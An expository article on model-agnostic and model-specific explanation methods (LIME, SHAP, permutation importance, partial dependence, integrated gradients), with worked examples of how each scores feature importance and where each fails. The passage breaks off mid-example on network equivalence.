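# Model-agnostic and model-specific explanations, and what linear coefficients do and do not say about feature importance

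## What do "model-agnostic", "model-specific" and "feature importance" mean?

A machine-learning model is a function that turns a list of inputs, called features, into an output. A bank's loan-scoring model might take in an applicant's income, number of missed payments and combined credit card limit, and return a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. The function's parameters are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit past cases. A simple model may have a dozen parameters, but a large neural network has billions, and nobody can tell from reading them why a given input produced its output.

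People build explanation methods to close that gap, and they usually sort the explanations into two kinds. A model-agnostic explanation uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure applies to any model. A model-specific explanation uses the structure or internal values of one family of models, such as decision trees or neural networks. Both kinds often include a table of "feature importance", with one score per feature. Authors disagree about which methods count as model-agnostic, and "importance" covers at least five different questions, whose answers can differ for the same feature.

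### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can read them. The standard example is the linear model,

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ,

which multiplies each feature x by a number w, its coefficient or weight, and adds up the results along with a constant b. Suppose the bank's score is 500, plus 3 points for every £1,000 of income, minus 40 for every missed payment, plus 2 for every £1,000 of credit-card limit. Someone who earns £30,000, has missed one payment and has a £3,000 limit scores 500 + 90 − 40 + 6 = 556. Every term of the sum is there to see, which is why Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, count linear models as intrinsically interpretable. What a coefficient gives directly is quite narrow: raise that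 feature by one unit, hold the others still, and the output moves by w. Whether a large coefficient also marks an important feature is another matter, since (for one thing) the number changes if the bank records income in pounds instead of thousands.

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) contrasts models that are explainable by design with post-hoc explanation, where someone trains an unreadable model and explains it afterwards. A post-hoc explanation can be local or global. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) calls an explanation local if it accounts for a single prediction, such as why a loan applicant scored 556, and global if it describes how the features influence predictions across the whole dataset.

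Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave the model-agnostic approach its name in a short position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They argued for treating the model as a black box and explaining it from outside, by perturbing its inputs, fitting a readable model to its predictions, or both. Their method, LIME, does both. It varies one input, collects the black box's outputs and fits a simple model, often a linear one, that approximates the black box near that input.

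They claimed five advantages. Developers can use whatever model predicts best. They can choose the form and length of the explanation to suit the reader. The explanation can use different features from the model, so a model that works on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) can still be explained in words. Users do not have to learn a new kind of explanation when the model is replaced. Finally, different models can be compared using the same kind of explanation. In the example given, a logistic regression on single words and a neural network on sentence embeddings both classified the sentence "This is not bad.", and both classifications were explained with a bar chart of word weights.

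In that paper, Ribeiro and colleagues argued against using only readable models, and said little about model-specific explanations of unreadable ones. The advantages they gave for model-agnostic explanations are mostly ones of convenience. None of them is a reason to think that an explanation is right, which they treated as something to measure separately. They also conceded that explanations of single predictions may be inconsistent with one another, that a global picture may be hard to get for a very complex model, that some legal or ethical settings may demand exact explanations, and that a readable model may be the better choice where it is just as accurate.

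### How much of the model one can see

A model can be a black box to different degrees, depending on how much of it an outsider can see. At the lowest level of access, they see only labels, such as "approve" or "decline". At the next level, they also see a score that shows how close the decision was. The third level adds gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount. The fourth adds activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. The highest level adds the weights, the usual word for a network's parameters. Anyone who has the weights and the network's design can compute everything at the lower levels for any input.

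Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take their names for these levels from security and software testing. Black-box access lets a user query the system and analyse its outputs. White-box access gives full access to weights, activations and gradients, and lets the user fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access is anything in between. They add a separate category, outside-the-box access, for information such as training data and documentation, which inspecting the weights cannot replace.

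Sources differ on where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Casper and colleagues count the probabilities from which a language model samples its next word as grey-box information, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, also lists access to log-probabilities separately from black-box access. Writers on explanation tend to treat a score as an ordinary output. LIME, as originally described, uses class probabilities, but Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, list it as a black-box method, as others do. An explanation method advertised as needing only black-box access may therefore need scores as well as labels.

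### Integrated gradients, a borderline case

The usual taxonomy conflates the access a method needs with the range of models it covers. In their handbook entry *Model-Specific vs Model-Agnostic Explainers*, Pratesi and Guidotti give "generalizable" and "not generalizable" as synonyms for "model-agnostic" and "model-specific". Their example is a method that measures distances between the trees of a random forest, a model that pools many decision trees. This method cannot explain a neural network, which has no trees.

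Explanations also differ in what they depend on. Two neural networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have quite different weights. An explanation that is the same for both explains the function they compute, while one that differs depends on how each network was built. This is separate from the question of access, because a method may need to look inside a model and still produce a result that doesn't depend on that model's particular internals.

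Integrated gradients divides one prediction among the features by adding up gradients between a baseline (a reference input, such as an all-black image) and the input in question. It needs the model's gradients, so access to outputs alone is not enough. But *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced the method, requires implementation invariance, meaning that any two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must get identical attributions. Integrated gradients meets this requirement because a function's gradient is the same however the function is implemented. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through a network one layer at a time, does not meet it, because it can divide the same prediction differently for two such networks.

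Recent papers disagree on whether integrated gradients is model-specific or model-agnostic. Oliva and Lago-Fernández class it, like LRP, as model-specific because such methods use a network's internals. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list it with LIME under "post-hoc model-agnostic attribution methods". Bley and colleagues also call it model-agnostic, because it treats the model as a function. Grégoire Montavon co-wrote these last two papers, so their classifications are not fully independent. *No Masks Needed* (2025), by a different group, derives image segmentations from a classifier. It uses integrated gradients on the ground that the method is model-agnostic and so compatible with most models.

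Both sides are right about how the method works, but Oliva and Lago-Fernández classify it by what it needs, while Bley and colleagues classify it by how it treats the model. "Compatible with most models" needs a caveat, which Bley and colleagues supply themselves. Gradient-based explanations do not apply to a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a new case by majority vote among the most similar past cases. Its output jumps from one label to another, with no slope in between.

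The access requirement is also less strict than it looks. Someone who sees only the model's scores, to enough decimal places, can estimate a gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn and querying the model again. But this can take many queries. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, estimating even 20 gradients this way would take about 200,000 queries.

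It is clearest to use "model-agnostic" only for explanations that rely solely on a model's inputs and outputs. Readers then know that anyone able to query the model could have produced the explanation. By this definition, integrated gradients is not model-agnostic, even though its result reveals nothing about how the network is built.

The tool from State and colleagues is a second case that is hard to classify. It reasons over the branching rules inside a decision tree, so it is model-specific when the bank's model is itself a tree. To explain any other model, it needs a surrogate, a tree trained to imitate the original. State and colleagues call the tool model-agnostic only if the surrogate imitates the original closely enough. That condition is sensible and applies to LIME as well, because an explanation based on a surrogate describes the surrogate, and the original only as far as the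 two agree.

### Five questions behind "importance"

*Feature Importance* (2023), a review of ways to score features in regression, states that "there is no ground truth for variable importance." In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) therefore treat importance as a family of questions, and define each one by stating when a feature has no importance. Their scheme covers four of the questions below directly, and groups methods for the remaining one, a feature's share of a single prediction, with those for the response of the model.

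Go back to the bank, whose linear model adds 2 points for every £1,000 of credit-card limit. Is the card limit an important feature?

One meaning of feature importance is how the output responds when the feature changes. For example, raising the limit on the form from £5,000 to £6,000, with everything else unchanged, might raise the score by 2. In a linear model, that holds for every applicant. In a more complicated model, the score might rise until the limit reached £20,000 and then stay flat, so the limit would matter for some applicants and not for others. Raskutti and colleagues therefore define "no effect" at several scales: anywhere, in some neighbourhood of a given input, or to first order at one point (a gradient of zero). No effect anywhere implies no effect nearby, which implies a zero gradient, but the reverse implications do not hold.

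An applicant whom the bank has just refused wants to know how much of their own score came from their credit limit. Answering that requires a baseline. If the average applicant has a limit of £8,000, our applicant with the £3,000 limit lost 10 points relative to the average, but gained 6 relative to someone with no credit cards. An applicant whose limit is exactly £8,000 gets a share of zero against the average, although the coefficient is 2 for everybody. Sundararajan and colleagues report that practitioners regularly debug linear models by looking at the coefficient times the feature value, which amounts to using a baseline of zero.

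The bank's risk department wants to know whether its predictions of who repays would get worse without the card limit. Raskutti and colleagues measure this as the lowest expected error that a class of models can reach without the feature, minus the lowest it can reach with it. Here the difference may be close to zero, because other lenders set card limits based on income and repayment record, and the bank already has both on its form. But if the bank keeps its present model and feeds it scrambled limits, accuracy may well drop, because that model gives the limit a weight of 2 whether or not a retrained model would need it. People call both measures the feature's importance for accuracy.

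One can also ask whether the limit is associated with repayment, which the bank can check without a model. If its records show that people with high limits repay more often, there is a marginal association. But among people with the same income, repayment record and everything else, the limit may make no further difference to the odds of repayment, in which case there is no conditional association. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing importance scores, treats marginal versus conditional association as a central distinction among the methods.

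The last question is whether a higher limit causes people to repay. If the card companies raised the applicant's limit tomorrow, the applicant's finances would be no better, and the extra room to borrow might even make default more likely. A feature X has no causal importance for an outcome Y if P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y when someone intervenes to set X to x, is the same for every x. *xplainfi* warns that an importance score does not establish a causal effect. But a feature without a causal effect can still deserve a nonzero score on other measures of importance. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) points out that an algorithm may rely heavily on a predictor known to have no causal effect, and that we would want an explanation to reveal this.

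No single score can answer all these questions, because they concern different things. The response and the share (once someone has fixed the baseline) are facts about the bank's model, so they would stay the same even if every borrower's habits changed. Association and causation are facts about borrowers, whether or not the bank has a model. Accuracy depends on both the model and the borrowers.

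Someone can be right about one kind of importance and still do real damage with another. Raskutti and colleagues show that the common criteria of algorithmic fairness require different kinds of zero importance. Suppose the bank deletes the applicant's sex from the form. The score can no longer respond to it, so in that sense sex has zero importance. Demographic parity instead requires the score to be statistically independent of sex across the population, and the bank's model can still fail that test if income and the other entries on the form differ between men and women.

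## What can be learned about a model from its inputs and outputs alone?

Someone who can only query a model can still experiment on it by changing an input, querying again and comparing the outputs. The four main model-agnostic methods (partial dependence, permutation importance, LIME and Shapley values) all work this way. They differ in which inputs they change and how they summarise the results, so they can give the same feature different scores.

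A function small enough to work out by hand makes this visible:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂.

At the input (1, 1) it equals 3. The second term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Some of the methods also need a dataset. For those, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average zero.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

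To draw a partial dependence plot for the credit-card limit, a bank takes its file of past applicants, sets everyone's limit to £1,000, leaves the other entries alone and averages the scores that the model returns. It does the same for £2,000, £3,000 and so on, and plots the averages. For feature j and value v,

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v),

where the sum runs over the N applicants.

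In the small example, the partial dependence of x₂ at v is the average of 2x₁ + x₁v, which is (2 + v) times the average of x₁. Since x₁ averages zero, the plot is a flat line. This correctly shows that the average output would not change if everyone's x₂ moved to v. But x₂ affects the output in every case. Raising x₂ from −1 to 1 adds 2 to the output where x₁ is 1 and subtracts 2 where x₁ is −1.

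Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves use the same calculation without the averaging, so each applicant gets a separate line. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced them because the average can hide individual relationships. In the example, half the lines slope up and half slope down. Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, in the textbook chapter *Model Interpretation*, recommend always plotting the individual curves together with their average. If the curves are not parallel, the model may contain an interaction. In their own example, a model of German credit data, the curves for loan size were roughly parallel, so the average was a fair summary.

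### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman proposed permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, and others later extended it to any model. The analyst measures the model's error on a dataset, shuffles one column so that each applicant receives somebody else's value, and measures the error again. The importance of feature j is the increase:

Iⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

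where yᵢ is what actually happened and L measures how far off a prediction is. So this method needs the true outcomes as well as the model's outputs. Dandl and colleagues advise using data that the model did not see in training, and repeating the shuffle to average out luck. In their credit model, shuffling the status of the applicant's current account multiplied the error rate by about 1.18, more than shuffling any other feature did.

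*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that if L is the squared error and the model predicts perfectly, a feature's importance equals the average squared change in the output when a random draw replaces the feature's value. For x₂ in the example, that change is x₁ times the difference between the old and new x₂, and its square averages 2. For x₁, it is (2 + x₂) times the difference between the old and new x₁, and its square averages 10. The importance of x₂ is positive even though its partial dependence plot is flat, because squaring prevents the rises and falls in the output from cancelling. Both results are correct, since replacing x₂ with random draws makes the predictions worse without changing their average.

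### LIME

LIME explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by describing the input in terms of components that a person can read, such as the words of an email or the patches of an image. LIME makes many altered copies by switching off random sets of components, and queries the model on each copy. It weights each copy z by its closeness to the original x, usually with

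π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D is a distance and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, it fits a linear model g, with at most K non-zero coefficients, that makes the weighted error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

For numerical features one can sample values around the input instead of switching features off. Around (1, 1), write x₁ = 1 + a and x₂ = 1 + b. Then

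f = 3 + 3a + b + ab.

If a and b vary independently and symmetrically around zero, the best linear fit has slopes of 3 and 1. These slopes are also the gradient of f at this input, and they describe how the output responds to small changes from it. At (−1, 1), the slope for x₂ would be −1.

The linear model misses the term ab, which tends to be larger when the samples are more spread out. If a and b each have standard deviation s, the linear model accounts for a fraction 10/(10 + s²) of the variation in f, which is 99.9% for s = 0.1, 91% for s = 1 and 53% for s = 3. Anyone using LIME can estimate this fraction from the samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting it to the user.

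LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure alone would not have shown that the classifier was relying on email headers.

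The local model can also fit too poorly to support the explanation. Dandl and colleagues used a close relative of LIME to explain why their credit model gave an applicant, "Charlie", a 60% chance of being a good risk. Of the two reasons in the explanation, the lack of a current account had the larger effect, −0.10. When they checked the local model on Charlie and the nine most similar applicants, it differed from the credit model by 0.112 on average. They judged this good agreement, but the average difference is larger in size than either effect in the explanation.

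### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's winnings fairly among its players. To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the players and the difference between the prediction and a baseline output as the winnings. The calculation starts from the baseline (0, 0), where f is 0, and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. If x₁ is switched first, f rises by 2, and switching x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ is switched first, f doesn't change, because x₁ is still zero, and switching x₁ then adds 3. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of 2.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

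With p features, the formula is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

The Shapley values of 2.5 and 0.5 add up to 3, the difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0). The interaction contributes 1 to that difference, and the Shapley values split it equally between the two features. The slopes of 3 and 1 add up to 4, but slopes measure how fast f changes with each feature and don't have to sum to the difference. A Shapley value of 0.5 doesn't predict how f responds when x₂ changes. Shapley values also depend on the baseline. Measured from (−1, −1), where f is −1, the same input gets 4 for x₁ and 0 for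 x₂.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version of this method SHAP and argued for preferring it to other ways of dividing a prediction. They set three requirements. The scores and the baseline output must add up to the prediction. A feature that is absent from the input must get zero. If a change to the model leaves a feature contributing at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. Among explanations that add up one score per feature, only the Shapley value meets all three. But the theorem takes v as given, and computing v(S) requires deciding what to feed the model in place of the features outside S.

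The same paper introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates all the scores with one regression. Like LIME, it switches features on and off, queries the model and fits a linear model to the outputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) accordingly treats it as a case of approximating the model with a simpler function. The difference from LIME's usual settings is in the weights. A pattern with s of the p features switched on gets the weight

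(p − 1) / [C(p, s) · s · (p − s)],

where C(p, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of p. When all features are on or all are off, the weight is infinite, which forces the linear model to match the real one exactly at those two points.

In the example, the linear model must therefore give 0 at (0, 0) and 3 at (1, 1), so the two scores must add up to 3. The other two patterns, with outputs f(1, 0) = 2 and f(0, 1) = 0, carry equal weight. The scores closest to 2 and 0 that add up to 3 are 2.5 and 0.5, the Shapley values. If we instead use a LIME-style weighting on the same four points, with each switched-off feature cutting the weight to a third, the scores are 2.75 and 0.75, and the fitted model gives 2.94 at (1, 1) instead of 3. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb and do not in general produce Shapley values.

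With many features, there are too many patterns to run them all, so KernelSHAP uses a sample. The older approach samples orders of the features and averages each feature's contribution. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two approaches on two decision trees, one that used ten features and one that used three out of a hundred, and found KernelSHAP's regression much more accurate.

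### What to put in place of a removed feature

All four methods depend on how they "remove" a feature, which is rarely shown in their output. A model that expects ten numbers will not run on nine, so removing a feature means replacing its value. Partial dependence gives every row the same value, and permutation importance uses a value from another row. LIME usually uses a grey patch for images, and for text it leaves the word out. The original definition of SHAP uses the average prediction over inputs that share the known features. In practice, as Lundberg and Lee explain, people commonly assume that the features are independent and draw the missing ones from the data without regard to the known ones.

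Shuffling a feature does little harm if the features are independent, but otherwise it produces inputs that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues cite retired children as another example, and warn that SHAP has the same problem when it draws the missing features independently.

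A model's output for an input unlike any in its training data is close to arbitrary, because no training case tested it. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so that only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) occur, and compare f with a second model, g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 1. Both models return 3 for the first input and −1 for the second, so no data could favour one over the other. Shuffling x₂ creates inputs such as (1, −1), where f gives 1 and g gives 3. The permutation importance of x₂ is therefore 2 for f and 0 for g, but the scores differ only because shuffling creates inputs that never occur.

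Hooker and Mentch showed the same effect in trained models. They generated data from a linear formula with ten features, in which x₁ to x₅ each had a coefficient of 1 and x₉ had 1.2. They then trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases at a time and ranked the features by permutation importance. When all the features were independent, the ranking was the same for all three kinds of model. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, those two ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅ in the forests and networks, and often above x₉. The order remained correct in the linear models.

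In a second simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, each tree used the nearest cases it had, so x₂ affected the prediction. The neural networks had a different problem in the empty corners, where the predictions of a hundred networks trained on such data differed from one another much more than elsewhere.

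These scores are correct in one sense, because the forest's predictions do depend on x₂ in those corners. That may be useful to someone who wants to know whether a model uses a feature at all. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that a closely related measure with independent replacement is zero exactly when the model does not depend on the feature. But it is a mistake to read the score as a description of how the model treats real cases or how the world works.

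The alternative is to draw the replacement from values that are plausible given the other features. This keeps the inputs realistic, but it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, so the Shapley values for g at (1, 1) are 1 for each feature, even though g ignores x₂. With independent replacement they are 2 and 0. Realistic replacement also requires a model of how the features depend on one another, which is hard to build when there are many features. Borgonovo and colleagues propose methods for realistic replacement, including a form of conditional permutation. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the features' dependence is described by a Gaussian copula, but the proof does not cover other forms of dependence.

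Methods for text usually delete a word rather than replace it. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores each word by how much the model's confidence in its original label drops when the word is deleted. The shortened sentence may be ungrammatical, so a drop can reflect the odd wording as well as the missing meaning. The paper also tests whether the top-scoring word stays the same after small edits such as typos, dropped words or paraphrases. The top-scoring word changed in 47% of cases for two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and in 12.5% for four larger and newer ones. The rates were nearly the same among cases where the predicted label stayed the same.

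### How many queries each method needs

The costs differ enough to decide which method is practical.

| Method | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, one feature | cases × values tried | 300 cases, 25 values: 7,500 |
| Permutation importance, all features | cases × features × repetitions, plus one pass over the unshuffled data | 330 cases, 10 features, 100 repetitions: 330,330 |
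| LIME, one prediction | number of samples | 5,000 |
| Word deletion, one prediction | words + 1 | 200 words: 201 |
| Exact Shapley values, one prediction, single baseline | 2ᵖ for p features | 10 features: 1,024; 30 features: over a billion |

The last row grows so fast because v(S) must be computed for every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. If the baseline is a set of 100 typical cases instead of one, the number of queries is 100 times higher. KernelSHAP avoids this by sampling, which introduces some error. For linear models and decision trees, there are exact shortcuts that use the model's structure.

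How long the queries take depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 5,000 samples took less than three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, but that explaining one prediction of an image-recognition network took about ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues say word deletion may take too much computation to run on every prediction of a deployed language model, and recommend it for testing before release and for selective audits.

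### Rudin's objection

All of these methods leave the original model as it is and add a simpler description. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this approach for serious decisions, such as those in bail or medicine. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

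Dandl and colleagues trained a small decision tree to imitate their credit model. The two agreed on 82% of 330 applicants, which they considered good enough to interpret the tree. But both models rated most applicants good risks. Of the 85 applicants that at least one model rated a bad risk, the two agreed on only 26. If the credit model rejected an applicant, the tree used to explain that decision could easily have accepted them.

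Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a model's output well and still attribute it to the wrong features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear, and may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. If a linear model cannot capture the real effect of age, it can wrongly attribute part of that effect to race.

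She concludes that people should use models that are readable in the first place. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes allowing a black box in such decisions only if the deployer can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. She expects such proofs to be rare, because she denies that readable models are generally less accurate on tables of meaningful features. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does.

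The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation often cannot be completely faithful without describing the whole model. The argument is weaker against a partial dependence curve or an exact Shapley value, which are incomplete but can be correct averages even when individual cases differ from them. Rudin suggests calling such results "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations, and she co-wrote the paper by Borgonovo and colleagues that tries to improve importance scores. The COMPAS example also doesn't apply to every method. ProPublica's model described a pattern in existing scores. If someone could query the model being explained and change only race, the score would stay the same if the model did not use race.

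### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

One can measure how much an explanation leaves out by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from it, as Selbæk and Hammer (2026) do in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, then add up the curves' values at a new case's feature values, plus a constant to set the overall level. Partial dependence already provides curves. For SHAP and LIME, they compute scores for many training cases, sort the cases into 20 bins by feature value and average the scores in each bin. They fit nothing else, so a good reconstruction is due to the explanation.

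They avoided a more obvious test for SHAP. The SHAP scores for a case always add up to its prediction (measured from the baseline), so one could predict a new case by averaging these totals over similar training cases. But made-up scores with the same totals would predict exactly as well, so one would learn nothing about the explanation from the test.

The study covered 13 real datasets and four kinds of model: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. For each combination, it used 20 random splits, with explanations computed on three quarters of the data and reconstructions tested on the rest. The score was R², the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the reconstruction accounts for. SHAP scored 0.798, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. Scrambling the curves brought every score below zero, so the scores do depend on what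 the explanations contain.

SHAP's lead over partial dependence depends on the features being correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible approximation without interactions. In the small example that sum is 2x₁, which captures 80% of the variance of f, the most that any sum of single-feature curves could capture. SHAP was 0.005 behind partial dependence on artificial data with independent features, but 0.096 ahead on the real data.

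Another test measured how well the reconstructions predict the real outcomes on the eight datasets with two possible outcomes. It used AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917, and a readable additive model, trained directly on the outcomes with one curve per feature, reached 0.900. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895, the one from partial dependence 0.890 and the one from LIME 0.845. An ordinary linear model reached 0.883.

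Selbæk and Hammer think this evidence tends to count against Rudin's view, because the readable model is less accurate than the black box and the explanations convey almost as much about the outcome as the readable model does. But the figures can also be read in her favor. Switching to the readable model lowers AUC by 0.017, and its curves describe the model completely. With the black box and SHAP, the curves leave out about a fifth of the variation in the predictions, and that part still affects people's decisions. Rudin had already objected to comparisons on fixed datasets, because in her experience a readable model helps analysts find and correct faults in the data. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

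The authors say that their results do not settle the dispute, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions. They acknowledge that their test does not measure how well an explanation describes interactions or whether a person could understand it, and that they did not vary the test's bin settings. They left out one dataset because the partial dependence reconstruction of one model was so inaccurate that it dominated the averages, and they admit that this removed a real example of the failure their theory predicts.

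Their estimate that correlated features lower R² by only 1–2% on typical tables looks too optimistic. It matches their results on artificial data with a correlation of 0.3, but on the real datasets, R² rose from 0.702 to 0.805 when each partial dependence curve could be stretched or shrunk to fit. That increase is far more than 2%, though correlation may not be the only reason for it.

As a control, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the black box's predictions in bins of each feature and used those averages as curves, with no explanation method involved. After the same stretching, these curves reached an R² of 0.781, against 0.805 for partial dependence and 0.823 for SHAP. Such averages credit a feature with the effects of everything that correlates with it, whether or not the model uses that feature. A reconstruction can therefore score almost as well as the best explanations and still rely on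 the wrong features, which is the mistake Rudin attributes to ProPublica.

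## What can inputs and outputs not settle?

An auditor who could query a model on every possible input would know everything about its behaviour but not how it computes its answers. No real auditor can try every input, so some behaviour may also go unnoticed. Most explanations then reduce the outputs to one score per feature, which discards information the auditor had.

### Networks that agree on every input

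A typical unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by an incoming weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer multiplies the result, called the unit's activation, by the unit's outgoing weight. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and has an outgoing weight of 3. At the input (1, 1), its activation is 1 and it contributes 3 to the next layer.

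Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 changes the activation at (1, 1) to ReLU(20 − 10) = 10, but the contribution is still 10 × 0.3 = 3. The contribution stays the same at every input and for every positive scaling factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). (If the unit has a constant, c must multiply that too.) Someone who reads the activations will therefore find a tenfold difference between two networks that give the same output for every query.

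*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this rescaling does not preserve the function for units with sigmoid or tanh activations instead of ReLU. Reordering the units within a layer, however, preserves the function whatever the activation. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses two other changes that preserve the outputs. One duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. The other adds a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

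Queries can still reveal a good deal about a network's interior. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), if rescaling and reordering units are the only changes that preserve a network's function, it is often possible to reconstruct the network up to those two changes, both in theory and in practice. But some networks can be changed in other ways without changing their function, and no query can reveal a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero.

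Classifiers have another kind of slack. They usually compute one number per class, called a logit, and turn the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Adding the same amount g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(g(x)), so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any function of the input. For example, a classifier with two classes might have logits x₁ and 0. If we add 5x₂ to both, the probabilities still depend only on x₁, but the first logit becomes x₁ + 5x₂, and its derivative with respect to x₂ is five times its derivative with respect to x₁.

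*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concludes that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own. It recommends measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy, not in logits, when testing an explanation by deleting pixels. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an alteration to VGG19, an image classifier. Heatmaps computed from the altered model's logits kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture, while those computed from its probabilities did not change.

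Logit gradients in ordinary networks tend to pick out sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also form a rough model of what images of each class look like. When they trained networks to improve that model, the gradients became more structured, and when they made it worse, the gradients deteriorated. If they are right, a convincing heatmap may reflect what the network has learned about the images more than how it tells the classes apart.

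### When equivalent models should get the same explanation

Two networks are equivalent if they return the same output for every input, and implementation invariance requires that they receive identical attributions. An explanation computed only from queries meets this requirement, apart from differences caused by random sampling. Methods that use a network's internals can violate it.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two small networks:

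F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only where x₁ is below 1, and both networks return zero there, so F and G are equivalent. Both return 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

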